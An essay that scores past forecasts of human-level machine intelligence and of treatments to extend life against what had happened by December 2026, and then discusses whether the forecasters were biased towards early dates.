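Herbert Simon made his ten-year prediction with Allen Newell. Simon (1998) confirmed in an email that they announced it at a meeting in 1957 and published it in 1958, which may be why some writers put the deadline at 1968 instead of 1967. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the wording, which said a computer would be chess champion "unless the rules bar it from competition". Simon and Newell had little evidence to support the prediction. One computer played a fair game of checkers, and several others could play rudimentary chess. Their own chess program, which they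 wrote with Cliff Shaw, took more than an hour per move, according to Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine.

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. Simon had expected this to happen within ten years of his forecast, so his date was 30 years too early.

John McCarthy made a more modest forecast in 1968. After losing a chess game to David Levy, the Scottish champion, at a party of Donald Michie's, he told Levy that a program would be able to beat him within ten years. Levy offered to bet on it. Michie, Seymour Papert and a fourth researcher joined McCarthy's side, and the stakes reached £1,250. In the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, Levy explained that he saw no point in playing a formal match before 1977 because no program was good enough. In 1978 he played Chess 4.7 in Toronto. He drew the first game, lost the fourth and won the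 other three, for a final score of 3½ to 1½ (the Chess Programming Wiki has the moves). McCarthy, Michie and Papert paid promptly.

Levy finally lost a match to a computer in December 1989, when Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, beat him 4–0. McCarthy's date was therefore 11 years too early. Levy, in contrast, underestimated computers. In 1973 he correctly predicted that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years, but he also wrote that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction, and a computer beat the world champion 24 years later.

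### Why chess did not lead to general intelligence

Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. Deep Blue could play only chess because of how it chose its moves.

A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so three moves by each side make 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, possible sequences. A program can skip most of them. Once it finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it can ignore the other replies to that move. In the best case this cuts 1.8 billion sequences to about 86,000. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* credits the method to Simon and Newell, and to McCarthy and others who found it independently. So the main idea was available early, and much of what the programs lacked was speed. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second on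 chips that IBM had designed for chess. It still could not follow most games to the end, since there are around 10¹²⁰ possible games. Instead, it scored the positions it reached using rules that its engineers and grandmasters had tuned.

A program that plays this way needs a full list of legal moves, certainty about what each one does, and a reliable way to tell a good position from a bad one. Chess provides the first two, and experts could supply most of the third. In Michie's example, someone walking to the tobacconist's has none of them. Deep Blue's engineers therefore won without solving the problems that were delaying general intelligence. In 1997 McCarthy compared computer chess to what genetics would have become if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race.

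### What machines could do by December 2026

General intelligence has no equivalent of a title match, so the fairest test is to take the abilities that the forecasters named.

**Reading Shakespeare and telling a joke.** Machines can now do both of these things from the *Life* quotation. A chatbot can explain a pun in *Hamlet* or argue about what a sonnet means. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes computers as able to "converse and think about hard problems" and treats the popular version of the Turing test as passed. OpenAI sells these systems, but university researchers have reached similar results. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a program at the same time. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had been told to play a human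 character. The psychologists Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz found in 2024 that people rated ChatGPT's jokes as funnier than most of those written by members of the public.

**Proving theorems.** In 1957 Simon and Newell also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. If that counts as important, the forecast was 29 years too early.

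No one disputes the importance of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. He wrote it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis rather than an easier one, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

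Alpöge had worked with Claude for months, but wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also said he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A machine working with a professional mathematician had therefore done mathematics that the best mathematicians had failed to do for 167 years.

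I. J. Good expected an "explosion" once machines could design better machines. The leading AI companies have begun to measure how close they are to this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) estimated how often the company's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, finished the research work staff gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finished 46% unaided in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did best at monitoring training runs (79%) and worst at writing the code that runs finished models (25%). OpenAI warned that part of the improvement might come from changes in which tasks researchers handed over.

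Finishing an assigned task is also different from knowing what to try. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports where OpenAI's researchers said their ideas came from. Those who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming agent. One had thought of the main idea alone but could not get it to work well until Codex suggested a change. Others complained that the agents lacked "research taste". In a September report, OpenAI had set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher.

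Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) was more cautious and found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The Russian technology site iXBT gives the details in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to correct about 88% of code changes. The laboratory's index of model ability, based on 92 tests, had grown by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. The 30% increase was not statistically significant. The assessment relied partly on a survey of only 12 senior staff, so it could have missed a modest acceleration.

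Six weeks later, in an interview, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited its recent gains to "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to develop its successors (Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026)). His remarks don't necessarily contradict the October report, because Google had released another model in the meantime and progress can speed up while people are still involved in the work. But of the two, only the report is backed by measurements. Machines now help to design better machines, but the explosion Good described has not visibly begun. The consultancy Gladstone AI interviewed specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for an October report, and they expected full recursive self-improvement to start within 3 to 12 months, a shorter horizon than even the one in the Life quotation.

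**Greasing a car.** To grease an older car, a mechanic gets underneath, finds the fittings, wipes off the dirt and pushes a grease gun onto each one. There is no sign yet of a robot that can do this on an unfamiliar car. The nearest evidence is a housework test in September 2026, when the Californian company Figure had a humanoid robot tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed in 30 homes it had never entered. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), the robot had to complete the whole task, with at most one minute for each toy and three for each towel, and it failed if a person had to step in for safety.

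It succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for an otherwise identical system that had not first learned from Figure's large collection of data on human behaviour. This is remarkable progress, but a household would not put up with a helper that failed at nearly half its chores. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* adds that a robot for everyday use would also have to be safe around children, pets and hot appliances.

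Factory robots are more dependable because their surroundings are simpler. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that an earlier Figure robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into position for welding at a BMW plant in South Carolina in about 1,250 hours, or about one part every 50 seconds. The robot did the same job each time, and BMW had put up extra safety barriers. The article also reports that owners of 1X's home robot, NEO, can book a person to guide it remotely through chores it cannot manage by itself.

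Better language models have not closed the gap. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examines GPT-6 Astra's performance on 42 simulated robot tasks. The model excelled at arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, which takes some knowledge but little dexterity, and struggled with tasks that needed precise movements. Specialised robot models did well on the precise movements but struggled with tasks like the number tiles.

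Michie used the phrase "adult human level" in his 1972 poll without defining it. In December 2026 a machine can outdo almost any adult at mathematics and converse competently on nearly any subject, but it fails at many research tasks that a trained person would finish in an afternoon, and it is much worse than an ordinary adult at housework. Whether this counts as human level depends on how much weight a reader gives to the things machines still do badly. Simon's phrase, "any work that a man can do", leaves less room for argument because it includes housework.

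### The dates compared with the outcome

Two definitions cover most of the disagreement. Under the lenient one, a machine only has to do most of an educated adult's desk work, with a person checking the results. Machines reached this level gradually between about 2023 and 2026, and the calculations below use 2025. For forecasts of machines well beyond people, the lenient definition requires a machine to solve a famous research problem that the best human minds had failed to solve, and the date used is 2026. Under the strict definition, a machine must do everything the forecaster described, reliably and without help. None of the forecast machines existed by that standard in December 2026.

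| Forecast | Event | Date given | Lenient verdict | Strict verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | Really useful artificial brain | About 1979 (1972–1989) | 46 years early | At least 47 years early |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines capable of any work a man can do | 1980 | 45 years early | At least 46 years early |
| Good, 1962 | Machine that sets off explosive growth of science | 1978 | 48 years early | At least 48 years early |
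| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | By the end of 2000 | 26 years early | At least 26 years early |
| Minsky, 1967 | Few "compartments of intellect" left to people alone | 1987–1997 | 28 to 38 years early | At least 29 years early |
| Good, 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | About 1994 (1984–2004) | 32 years early | At least 32 years early |
| Life, 1970 (Minsky denied saying it) | General intelligence of an average human | 1973–1978 | 47 to 52 years early | At least 48 years early |
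| Michie's poll, 1972 | Adult human level | Median answer 50 years, or 2022 | 3 years early | At least 4 years early |
| Moravec, 1978 | Machines able to think as well as people | 1988 | 37 years early | At least 38 years early |
| JIPDEC, 1981 | Robots with senses and intelligence approaching people's | 1990s | 26 to 35 years early, on intelligence alone | At least 27 years early |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Nearly human ability in mathematics and science | Most likely 1995–2023; at the outside 1994–2048 | 2 years after the likely range | Outer range still open |
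| Waltz, 1988 | Intelligent machine | "Well beyond 2017" | Right | Right so far |
| Moravec, 1988 | Robots with human intelligence are common | By 2038 | Met 13 years ahead, if software counts | Date not yet reached |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Within the range | Range still open |
| Moravec, about 1999 | Robots start to rival human intelligence | By 2050 | Met 25 years ahead, if software counts | Date not yet reached |

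Everyone whose central date fell before 2001 was at least 25 years too early, and for them the choice of definition hardly matters. The Life forecast missed by at least 47 years on the lenient definition and 48 on the strict one, and Good's four dates missed by between 26 and 48 years. Even the latest year in any of Good's ranges, 2004, was more than 20 years before a machine solved a problem like the Riemann hypothesis.

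The definition matters much more for the later dates. If today's systems count, the median answer in Michie's poll was almost exactly right and Moravec's dates for robots were too late. If they don't, the poll's error grows every year, while Moravec's dates of 2038 and 2050 are still in the future. Waltz's forecast holds up well either way, but it was easier to get right because he said only when the machine would not arrive.

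### Luck or skill

With fifteen forecasts spread over more than 70 years, one or two could easily land near the right date by chance. A forecast deserves credit for skill if its reasoning also turned out to be right and worked for other dates.

Michie's respondents left no reasoning to check. A few different answers would also have changed the median. Of the 62 people in the published figures, 37 chose 50 years or less. If seven of them had instead chosen "more than 50 years", the median would have fallen there too, and the poll would not have produced the 2022 date that people now praise.

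The field's other forecasts also suggest that Michie's poll was roughly right by luck. A year after the poll, the 41 experts on the 1973 product panel expected machines that could tutor, diagnose and take dictation by the mid-1980s, so researchers apparently thought such machines would come decades before human-level intelligence. Most of the difficult products arrived between 2016 and 2024, shortly before or alongside the general systems. If the two groups thought alike, they were roughly right about when general systems would arrive but badly wrong to expect the products decades earlier. They may not have thought alike, since different people could have answered, and the panel's organisers had picked products that looked near.

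The poll's respondents deserve credit for their caution, which required judging that the problem was hard. A letter or diary in which one of them explained why they chose 50 years would help to show whether the answer was based on anything more than that judgement.

Moravec explained his reasoning, so it can be tested. In 1988 he estimated that the brain performs the equivalent of 10 trillion operations a second. By that measure, cheap computers matched the brain in 2020, and capable language models followed within about five years, in the order he expected. The computing speed these models need is also surprisingly close to his estimate. A model with 70 billion adjustable numbers needs about 140 billion operations to produce each word or piece of a word, so producing 50 of these a second takes 7 trillion operations a second.

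The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Even at 100 trillion operations a second, Moravec's higher estimate of the brain's power, a single computer would have needed more than 6,000 years to do this. OpenAI did it in months by running thousands of expensive chips together. Moravec had tied his dates to the price of a single machine with the power of one brain, but the companies that built systems like GPT-4 spent vastly more. His dates were close partly because investors paid for learning methods that need far more experience than a child does.

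The same method had also given him 1988, which was 37 years too early. He showed some skill in learning from that error and correcting his figures, but he mostly guessed how much extra time to allow for the programs.

The best evidence of Moravec's forecasting skill is that he and some of his contemporaries correctly expected seeing and moving to be harder for machines than reasoning. Few people outside the field would have guessed that a machine would prove the Riemann hypothesis while the best household robots still failed at nearly half their chores. Moravec's forecast that robots with human intelligence will be common by 2038 depends on engineers solving the problems of seeing and moving within the next 12 years.

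## What happened to the dates for longer life, 1990 to 2026

People in rich countries live several years longer than they did in 1970, but nobody has proved that any treatment slows human ageing. Gerontologists and popular writers had expected such treatments to arrive at about the same time as thinking machines, which came decades later than most of their forecasters expected.

### How long people live now

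Demographers often look at women in the longest-lived country to see how far life expectancy can rise under good conditions. Norway held the record until the 1980s, and then Japan took it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *We Can Live Far Longer, Study Says*.

| Year | US, everyone | US, women | Women in the record country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 70.8 | 74.7 | About 77 (Norway) |
| 1990 | 75.4 | 78.8 | 81.9 (Japan) |
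| 2010 | 78.7 | 81.0 | 86.3 (Japan) |
| 2024 | 79.0 | 81.4 | 87.1 (Japan) |

Women in Hong Kong, which is a territory and not a country, now do slightly better than Japan's, at about 88.

American life expectancy rose by 4.6 years between 1970 and 1990 and by 3.3 over the next two decades, but it has risen by only 0.3 since 2010. It reached almost 79 in 2014, fell below 76.5 in 2021 during the pandemic, and set a record of 79 in 2024, according to The Independent's *US life expectancy hit an all-time high in 2024, CDC says*. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports that the death rate fell by another 4.6% in 2025. Life expectancy therefore probably set another record that year, but McPhillips (2026), in *US life expectancy on track to reach record high*, reports that a sharp drop in drug overdoses probably explains much of the improvement. Preventing overdoses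 saves mostly younger people and does not slow ageing.

Comfort had underestimated ordinary medicine. He told the actuaries that even a complete cure for heart disease, cancer and stroke would give people of 65 no more than two extra years. Americans of 65 could expect to live 15.2 more years in 1970 and 19.7 more in 2024, although all three diseases still kill many older Americans. Over the same period, doctors got better at treating many diseases, and people reached old age in better health, partly because fewer smoked.

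The greatest verified age is 122, reached by Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997. Nobody else has a verified age above 119. She was already in her mid-nineties when Comfort gave his address, so her long life did not come from the treatments he hoped for. Freethink's *If there is a maximum human lifespan, we’ve yet to reach it* describes a study's prediction that someone will break her record in the coming decades.

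A new record would not show that ageing had slowed, because if enough people reach 110, one of them will outlive Calment by luck. The demographer James Vaupel, in *Biodemography of human ageing* (2010), reported that people aged 110 to 114 have a 50% chance of dying each year, and that the few older cases fit the same rate. At that rate, about one in 4,000 people who reach 110 will reach 122.

### Olshansky and Vaupel on the trend

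In 1990 S. Jay Olshansky argued in the journal Science that life expectancy was "highly unlikely" to exceed 85. In 2024 he and his colleagues analysed death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the US and the eight longest-lived countries. Life expectancy in the longest-lived populations had risen by an average of six and a half years, according to the University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. That is 0.22 years, or about two months and three weeks, per calendar year.

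For most of the twentieth century, life expectancy in developed countries rose by about three years per decade. Olshansky's team found that gains had slowed almost everywhere except in South Korea and Hong Kong, which had made their large gains only recently. In Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, he calls this "a definitive yes" for his 1990 paper. The slowdown supports him, but Hong Kong's life expectancy for men and women combined has since risen slightly above 85, so his ceiling was slightly too low.

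Vaupel, who died in 2022, read the history differently. In 2002 he and Jim Oeppen found that life expectancy for women in the record-holding country had risen by three months a year for 160 years, with no sign of slowing. During that time, life expectancy had repeatedly passed the limits experts announced. French demographers replied in *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?* that the pace had varied, and was faster when medicine was defeating infections than when it was reducing heart disease.

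Vaupel and Olshansky disagree about how fast death rates will fall, but their estimates of how many people will reach 100 can't be compared directly because they use different assumptions. Vaupel wrote in 2010 that most children born since 2000 in countries with high life expectancy would reach 100 if death rates kept falling at their historical pace. Olshansky's team assumed that death rates would stay at their 2019 levels for the next hundred years, and put the chance for children born in 2019 at 12.8% for girls and 4.4% for boys in Hong Kong, and at 3.1% and 1.3% in the US.

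In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) forecast the average length of life of people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. Among women born from 1900 to 1938, the highest national average rose by 0.46 years with each year of birth. For later births, six forecasting methods gave a rise of between 0.22 and 0.29 years. More than half of the slowdown comes from children under five, whose death rates are already so low that further falls can add little to average length of life. Some of the methods had been too pessimistic about earlier generations, but not by enough to explain the whole slowdown.

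None of these generations reaches an average of 100 years in the forecasts. The fastest forecast would bring the average for women born in 2000 in the leading country into the high 90s, and about half of them might then reach 100, so Vaupel could still be right about them. For men, and for most other countries, his forecast looks much too high.

Some regions of Europe still fit his view fairly well. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, compared 450 regions in 13 countries. The average yearly gain in life expectancy fell from about 100 days for men and 72 for women in the 1990s to 55 and 35 in 2018–2019. In the top tenth of regions it fell less, from 90 days to 77 for men and from 60 to 44 for women between the 1990s and the 2010s. Life expectancy in the leading regions was therefore still rising, and much of Europe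 could catch up with them.

Whether Vaupel or Olshansky is right makes little difference to the forecasts of the 1970s and 1980s, because even Vaupel's three months a year is only a quarter of the pace needed for escape velocity. Both figures are for life expectancy at birth, so they include lives saved in childhood. For Americans aged 65, life expectancy has risen by an average of 0.08 years per calendar year since 1970.

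Vaupel did not think ageing had slowed either. He found that people were starting to deteriorate later than they used to, but then did so as fast as before. People of 80 now had the death rates that people once had at 70, and people of 90 had those once found at 80, a gain of 10 years at both ages. Comfort's treated man, by contrast, would age more slowly than other people, so his advantage would grow from 10 years at 80 to about 13 at 90.

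### Food restriction, antioxidants and rapamycin

Food restriction had the best evidence of any method for lengthening life in 1970. In the late 1980s two American teams began testing it on rhesus monkeys, giving some of them up to 30% less food than usual. Rhesus monkeys live about 26 years in captivity, so the results took more than two decades. At the University of Wisconsin, where Richard Weindruch had moved after his mouse experiments with Walford, the 76 monkeys were adults when they started. Those on the ordinary diet died at about 1.8 times the rate of those on the restricted one. At the National Institute on Aging, with about 120 monkeys, restriction did not lengthen life.

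Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller (2026), in *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*, point out that the comparison monkeys were heavier in the Wisconsin study, which found a benefit. Wisconsin let them eat freely from a sugary diet, while the institute gave its monkeys measured portions, so some of the benefit may have come from not overeating. Both studies found some improvements in health, but neither came close to the 20 to 40% gains seen in rodents.

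In the main human trial, CALERIE, researchers enrolled about 220 healthy adults who were not obese and asked some of them to eat 25% less for two years. That group managed a cut of about 12% and lost roughly a tenth of their weight, and their blood pressure and cholesterol improved. Researchers later tested stored blood samples with three "clocks", which are formulas that estimate ageing from chemical marks on DNA. One showed ageing 2 to 3% slower than in the comparison group, and the other two showed no effect. Two years is far too short to show whether anybody will live longer. Austad and colleagues conclude, as Comfort cautioned in 1970, that the diet could help only the very few people able to keep it up for decades.

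Antioxidants, which Comfort would have tried first and Pearson and Shaw recommended to millions, have done worse. A 2012 review by the Cochrane network pooled 78 medical trials with almost 300,000 people. Those who took antioxidant supplements did not live longer, and beta-carotene and vitamin E appeared to raise the death rate by about 5% and 3%. Most of these trials aimed at preventing particular diseases, and some used doses far smaller than Pearson and Shaw's, so they don't rule out every antioxidant. But if free radicals were a main cause of ageing and these pills stopped many of them, trials of this size should have shown some benefit.

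Rapamycin, a drug for transplant patients, has the strongest results in mice. A National Institute on Aging programme tests each substance at three laboratories, on genetically varied mice of both sexes, and publishes the failures as well. Rapamycin lengthened median life by 23% in males and 26% in females. Combined with the diabetes drug acarbose, it lengthened median life by 29% in males. It also worked in mice already in late middle age, as Comfort had hoped a human treatment would.

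About 80% of these mice die of tumours, so a drug could lengthen their lives just by delaying cancer. Austad and colleagues think rapamycin does more, because treated mice also had fewer signs of ageing in the liver, heart and tendons. There is little evidence in people. In the PEARL trial, more than 100 healthy adults took low weekly doses of rapamycin or a placebo for 48 weeks. The drug did not reduce fat around the organs, the main outcome, though women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue. If people responded as mice do, rapamycin might add about 20 years to their lives, but no trial has tested this.

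### Trials in late 2026 and what they measure

The trial closest to the hopes of the 1970s began in June 2026, when the Boston company Life Biosciences announced that it had treated the first person with partial cell reprogramming. *World-first* (Ledford 2026) describes how a virus carries three genes into nerve cells at the back of the eye, where an antibiotic switches them on. In the laboratory, these genes push adult cells back towards a younger state. The treatment has to stop before the cells stop being nerve cells, and researchers fear that it could make some cells cancerous. In 2020, the method restored some sight in old mice and in mice with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve.

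The company plans to treat up to 12 people with glaucoma and later a few with another eye disease. Husain reports in *It finally happened* that the trial mainly measures safety and whether patients tolerate the treatment. The company's chief scientist told Ledford that it was not attempting whole-body rejuvenation "at this point in time".

Other companies are testing drugs on single diseases. Regulators approve drugs for diseases, not for ageing, and a trial can show within months whether a patient sees better. BioAge Labs (2026) is giving an anti-inflammatory pill to about 180 people with diabetic eye disease and will judge it by their eyesight after 12 weeks. Rejuvenate Biomed (2026) is testing whether its drug improves muscle strength in older people with lung disease. Either drug might slow ageing, but these trials would not show it.

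Researchers who want to measure ageing itself mostly use clocks that estimate biological age. Garth (2026), in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*, reports that six clocks based on blood proteins gave younger readings in a trial of rentosertib, a drug for scarred lungs. This may only mean that the drug treated the disease, since very ill people who improve could look younger on almost any test. A Yale analysis of 51 trials, described in UA.News' *Yale scientists identify approaches linked to lower biological age*, found larger changes in people with diseases than in healthy people. Some prescription drugs, healthy diets and exercise lowered the readings, while supplements generally did not. The Yale team stressed that a lower reading does not prove that someone will live longer.

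Comfort's several dozen measurements had the same weakness. The longevity physician David Barzilai wants the field to demand "hard outcomes" in mammals instead of "an endless parade of biomarkers" (*Healthy life extension*, 2026). Measuring effects on human lifespan would take decades, so companies have little reason to try.

### New dates from Kurzweil and others

Forecasters still give dates much like those of the 1970s. The best known is from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who told an audience in March 2024 that "diligent" people would reach escape velocity by 2029. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical book chapter about him, also reports that he replied "Absolutely" when someone asked whether anyone in the room would live for 500 years.

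Kurzweil's evidence is mainly the history of technology. He argues that each generation of tools helps to build the next, so progress speeds up exponentially, as it has in computer chips. He expects artificial intelligence to speed up medicine in the same way, partly by testing drugs in simulations instead of people. His predictions have been more accurate for computing than for medicine. In 1990 he said a computer would beat the best human at chess by 2000, and one did in 1997. In 2009 he said that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of 40, but no such treatment existed when he turned 76 that year.

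To meet the 2029 date, the yearly gain would have to rise from about 0.2 to 1 within three years. Artificial intelligence can shorten the search for a drug, but it has not yet removed the wait to see what the drug does. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a lung drug, and dosed the first patient in its final-stage trial in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well, so the drug may not reach patients before 2029. Nobody can yet simulate a human body well enough to replace such a trial. Kurzweil's condition also makes his forecast hard to refute, since he could say that anyone who went on ageing had not been diligent enough.

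Menon (2017), in *Who Wants to Live Forever?*, collected several more dates from scientists. Aubrey de Grey, then at the SENS Research Foundation in California, thought repair technologies had a good chance of solving ageing within about 20 years, with enough money. His foundation was looking for enzymes to break the chemical bonds that stiffen arteries, much as Bjorksten had proposed 40 years earlier. João Pedro de Magalhães, of Liverpool University, expected drugs with modest effects to be widespread within 20 years, but thought radical life extension would take centuries at the current pace. Nir Barzilai, of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York, planned to start a trial of the diabetes drug metformin against ageing "next year", but was still trying to fund it in 2025.

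### The forecasts scored

In the table, "at least" means the event had not happened by December 2026, so the error is still growing. Where a forecaster gave a range, the error is measured from the last year of the range. The last five rows are newer forecasts, for comparison.

| Forecast | Event | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND panel, 1964 | Chemical treatment adds 50 years of life | Between 2020 and 2100 | Probably not yet due |
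| Drug company's panel, 1969 | "Significant extension" of life by controlling ageing | 1993 | At least 33 years early |
| Comfort, 1970 | Trial of slowing human ageing under way | 1975 | About 32 years early |
| Comfort, 1970 | Treatment that appears to slow human ageing | 1985 | At least 41 years early (38 if one clock is enough) |
| Comfort, 1970 | Proven way to add up to 20% to vigorous life | 1990 | At least 36 years early |
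| Kass, 1971 | 20 to 40 more useful years for some people | 2000 | Has not happened; research never went "full tilt" |
| Cryonics poll, 1975 | Freezing perfected and safe | 2000 | At least 26 years early |
| Martin, 1976 | A way to reverse ageing | 1981–1986 | At least 40 years early |
| Comfort, 1978 | Ageing "conquered" | 1988 | Has not happened; the US never mobilised |
| Strehler, 1978 | The "breakthrough" | 1981–2001 | At least 25 years early |
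| Segall, 1978 | Lifespan of 400 years or more | 1990s | At least 27 years early |
| Wilson, 1980 | First longevity pills | 1980–1995 | At least 31 years early |
| Esfandiary, 1980 | Survivors will "probably never die" | 2000 | At least 26 years early |
| Esfandiary, 1981 | Life expectancy "indefinite" | About 2010 | At least 16 years early |
| Drexler, 1986 | Conventional research "may" substantially lengthen lives | 1996–2006 | At least 20 years early, if ordinary medicine doesn't count |
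| Esfandiary, later | Survivors have a "very good chance" of living indefinitely | 2030 | Not yet due |
| Drexler, 1986 | Rejuvenation for people then aged 30 | 2040s–2050s | Not yet due |
| Drexler, 1986 | Revival of frozen patients | 2016–2086 | Range still open |
| Kurzweil, 2009 | Technology able to make him biologically 40 | 2024 | Missed |
| Vaupel, 2010 | Most children born since 2000 in long-lived countries reach 100, if progress continues | After 2100 | Not yet due; looks doubtful |
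| De Grey, 2017 | Something close to a solution to ageing, if funded | About 2037 | Not yet due |
| De Magalhães, 2017 | Longevity drugs widespread | By 2037 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | Escape velocity for the diligent | 2029 | Not yet due |

Comfort's 1975 date is the only one in the table whose event has clearly happened since. It required only that somebody run a trial, and the main phase of CALERIE, which began in 2007, roughly fits. His 1985 date is harder to judge than it looks, because it required only a treatment that appeared to slow ageing. A generous reader could count the one favourable ageing-clock result from CALERIE, reported in 2023, but that clock showed 2 to 3%, and Comfort had hoped for a gain of about 20%.

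Whether Wilson's forecast of longevity pills came true depends on what counts as one. Some people already take rapamycin or metformin in the hope of living longer, but Wilson plainly meant pills that extend life.

### Why ageing proved harder to date than machines

Researchers on ageing have had far fewer chances to learn from mistakes than researchers on computing. A change to a computer program takes hours or days to test, while a mouse experiment on lifespan takes about three years, so a laboratory that started in 1990 could have run 12 of them in a row by 2026. If a human trial had enrolled 50-year-olds in 1990, the survivors would be 86 in 2026, and most of the results would only now be coming in.

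Slow trials would not have hidden a dramatic success, though. An American aged 80 has roughly a 5% chance of dying within a year, and the risk rises by about 9% with each year of age. Out of 1,000 such people, about 270 would normally die within five years, compared with about 220 if a treatment stopped them from ageing. By Menzies's rule of thumb, that difference is large enough to be meaningful. A trial could therefore have detected a real cure for ageing within five years, but researchers had no treatment strong enough to test. Slow trials do little to excuse the forecasts of immortality, though they are a good excuse for forecasts of a 10 or 20% gain.

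Chess programmers could also tell whether their programs were improving, because a program wins or loses. Researchers have no agreed way to measure how fast a person is ageing. Austad and colleagues call this a main obstacle to developing drugs, and propose 12 indicators that slow-ageing mice seem to share, whether a diet, a drug or a mutation slowed their ageing. In mice, researchers can check such an indicator against actual lifespan within a few years. To check one in people, they need a treatment that lengthens human life, which is what they want the indicator to help them find.

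Treatments have also tended to work less well in people than in animals. Clearing out worn-out cells, which build up with age and inflame the tissue around them, lengthened the median life of mice by about 25% in a 2016 experiment. Unity Biotechnology, which Jeff Bezos helped fund, gave people with painful knees a drug meant to clear such cells. In 2020 the drug worked no better than a placebo, and the company closed in 2025. Even in mice, nine of the 14 drugs and combinations that have lengthened life in the National Institute on Aging's programme worked only in males.

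## Whether the forecasters were biased towards early dates

Most of the dates that people gave in the 1970s and 1980s for thinking machines and longer life have passed, and nearly all were too early. This looks like optimism bias, which here means a systematic tendency to predict events too early, whether or not the forecaster welcomes them. Leon Kass, for example, dreaded what longer lives might do to society, yet he thought some people could gain 20 to 40 useful years by 2000.

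### Censoring and selection

A record of forecasts is good evidence of bias towards early dates if it includes everybody's forecasts, the event has happened, and dates that were too early are more common, or much further off, than dates that were too late. Very few records meet all three conditions, and a record that doesn't can make sound forecasters look biased.

Suppose ten people forecast the same event, one for 1980, one for 1990 and so on up to 2070. Their median date is 2025. If the event comes in 2025, the group has no bias, because five dates are too early by 5 to 45 years and five are too late by the same amounts. But someone who judges the group in 2001 sees only three expired dates, 1980, 1990 and 2000, all of them too early. That person cannot yet score the other seven, which include the two closest to the truth.

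Until an event happens, a forecast of its date can be proved wrong only by being too early. Statisticians call such incomplete data censored. A list of failed predictions, however long, therefore proves very little by itself about whether the forecasters were biased towards early dates.

Counting the open dates along with the expired ones helps to test for bias. Three expired dates out of ten are no evidence of bias, but if eight of the ten had passed without the event, most of the group would be too early whenever it came. By December 2026, 14 of the 18 older forecasts of longer life in the scoring table had expired, and none had come true on time. Two of the 14 depended on a national research effort that no government made. Without those two, 12 of 16 had expired, so censoring cannot explain the result.

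Censoring explains even less of the record on machine intelligence. If the event is defined as a machine that can do most desk work, it has happened, so all 15 dates in that scoring table can be judged. Eleven were too early, two were about right and two were too late. Nine of the early ones missed by more than 25 years.

Selection is a more serious problem. Someone who thinks a thinking machine is 15 years away is more likely to write about it, and to be quoted by journalists, than someone who thinks it is a century away. Michie's 1972 poll shows how much this could matter. Of the 62 people in the published figures, 18 expected human-level machine intelligence within 20 years and 44 chose longer periods. If only those 18 had published their views, every forecast on record would have proved wrong by 1992, even though the median answer of all 62 was 2022.

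### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

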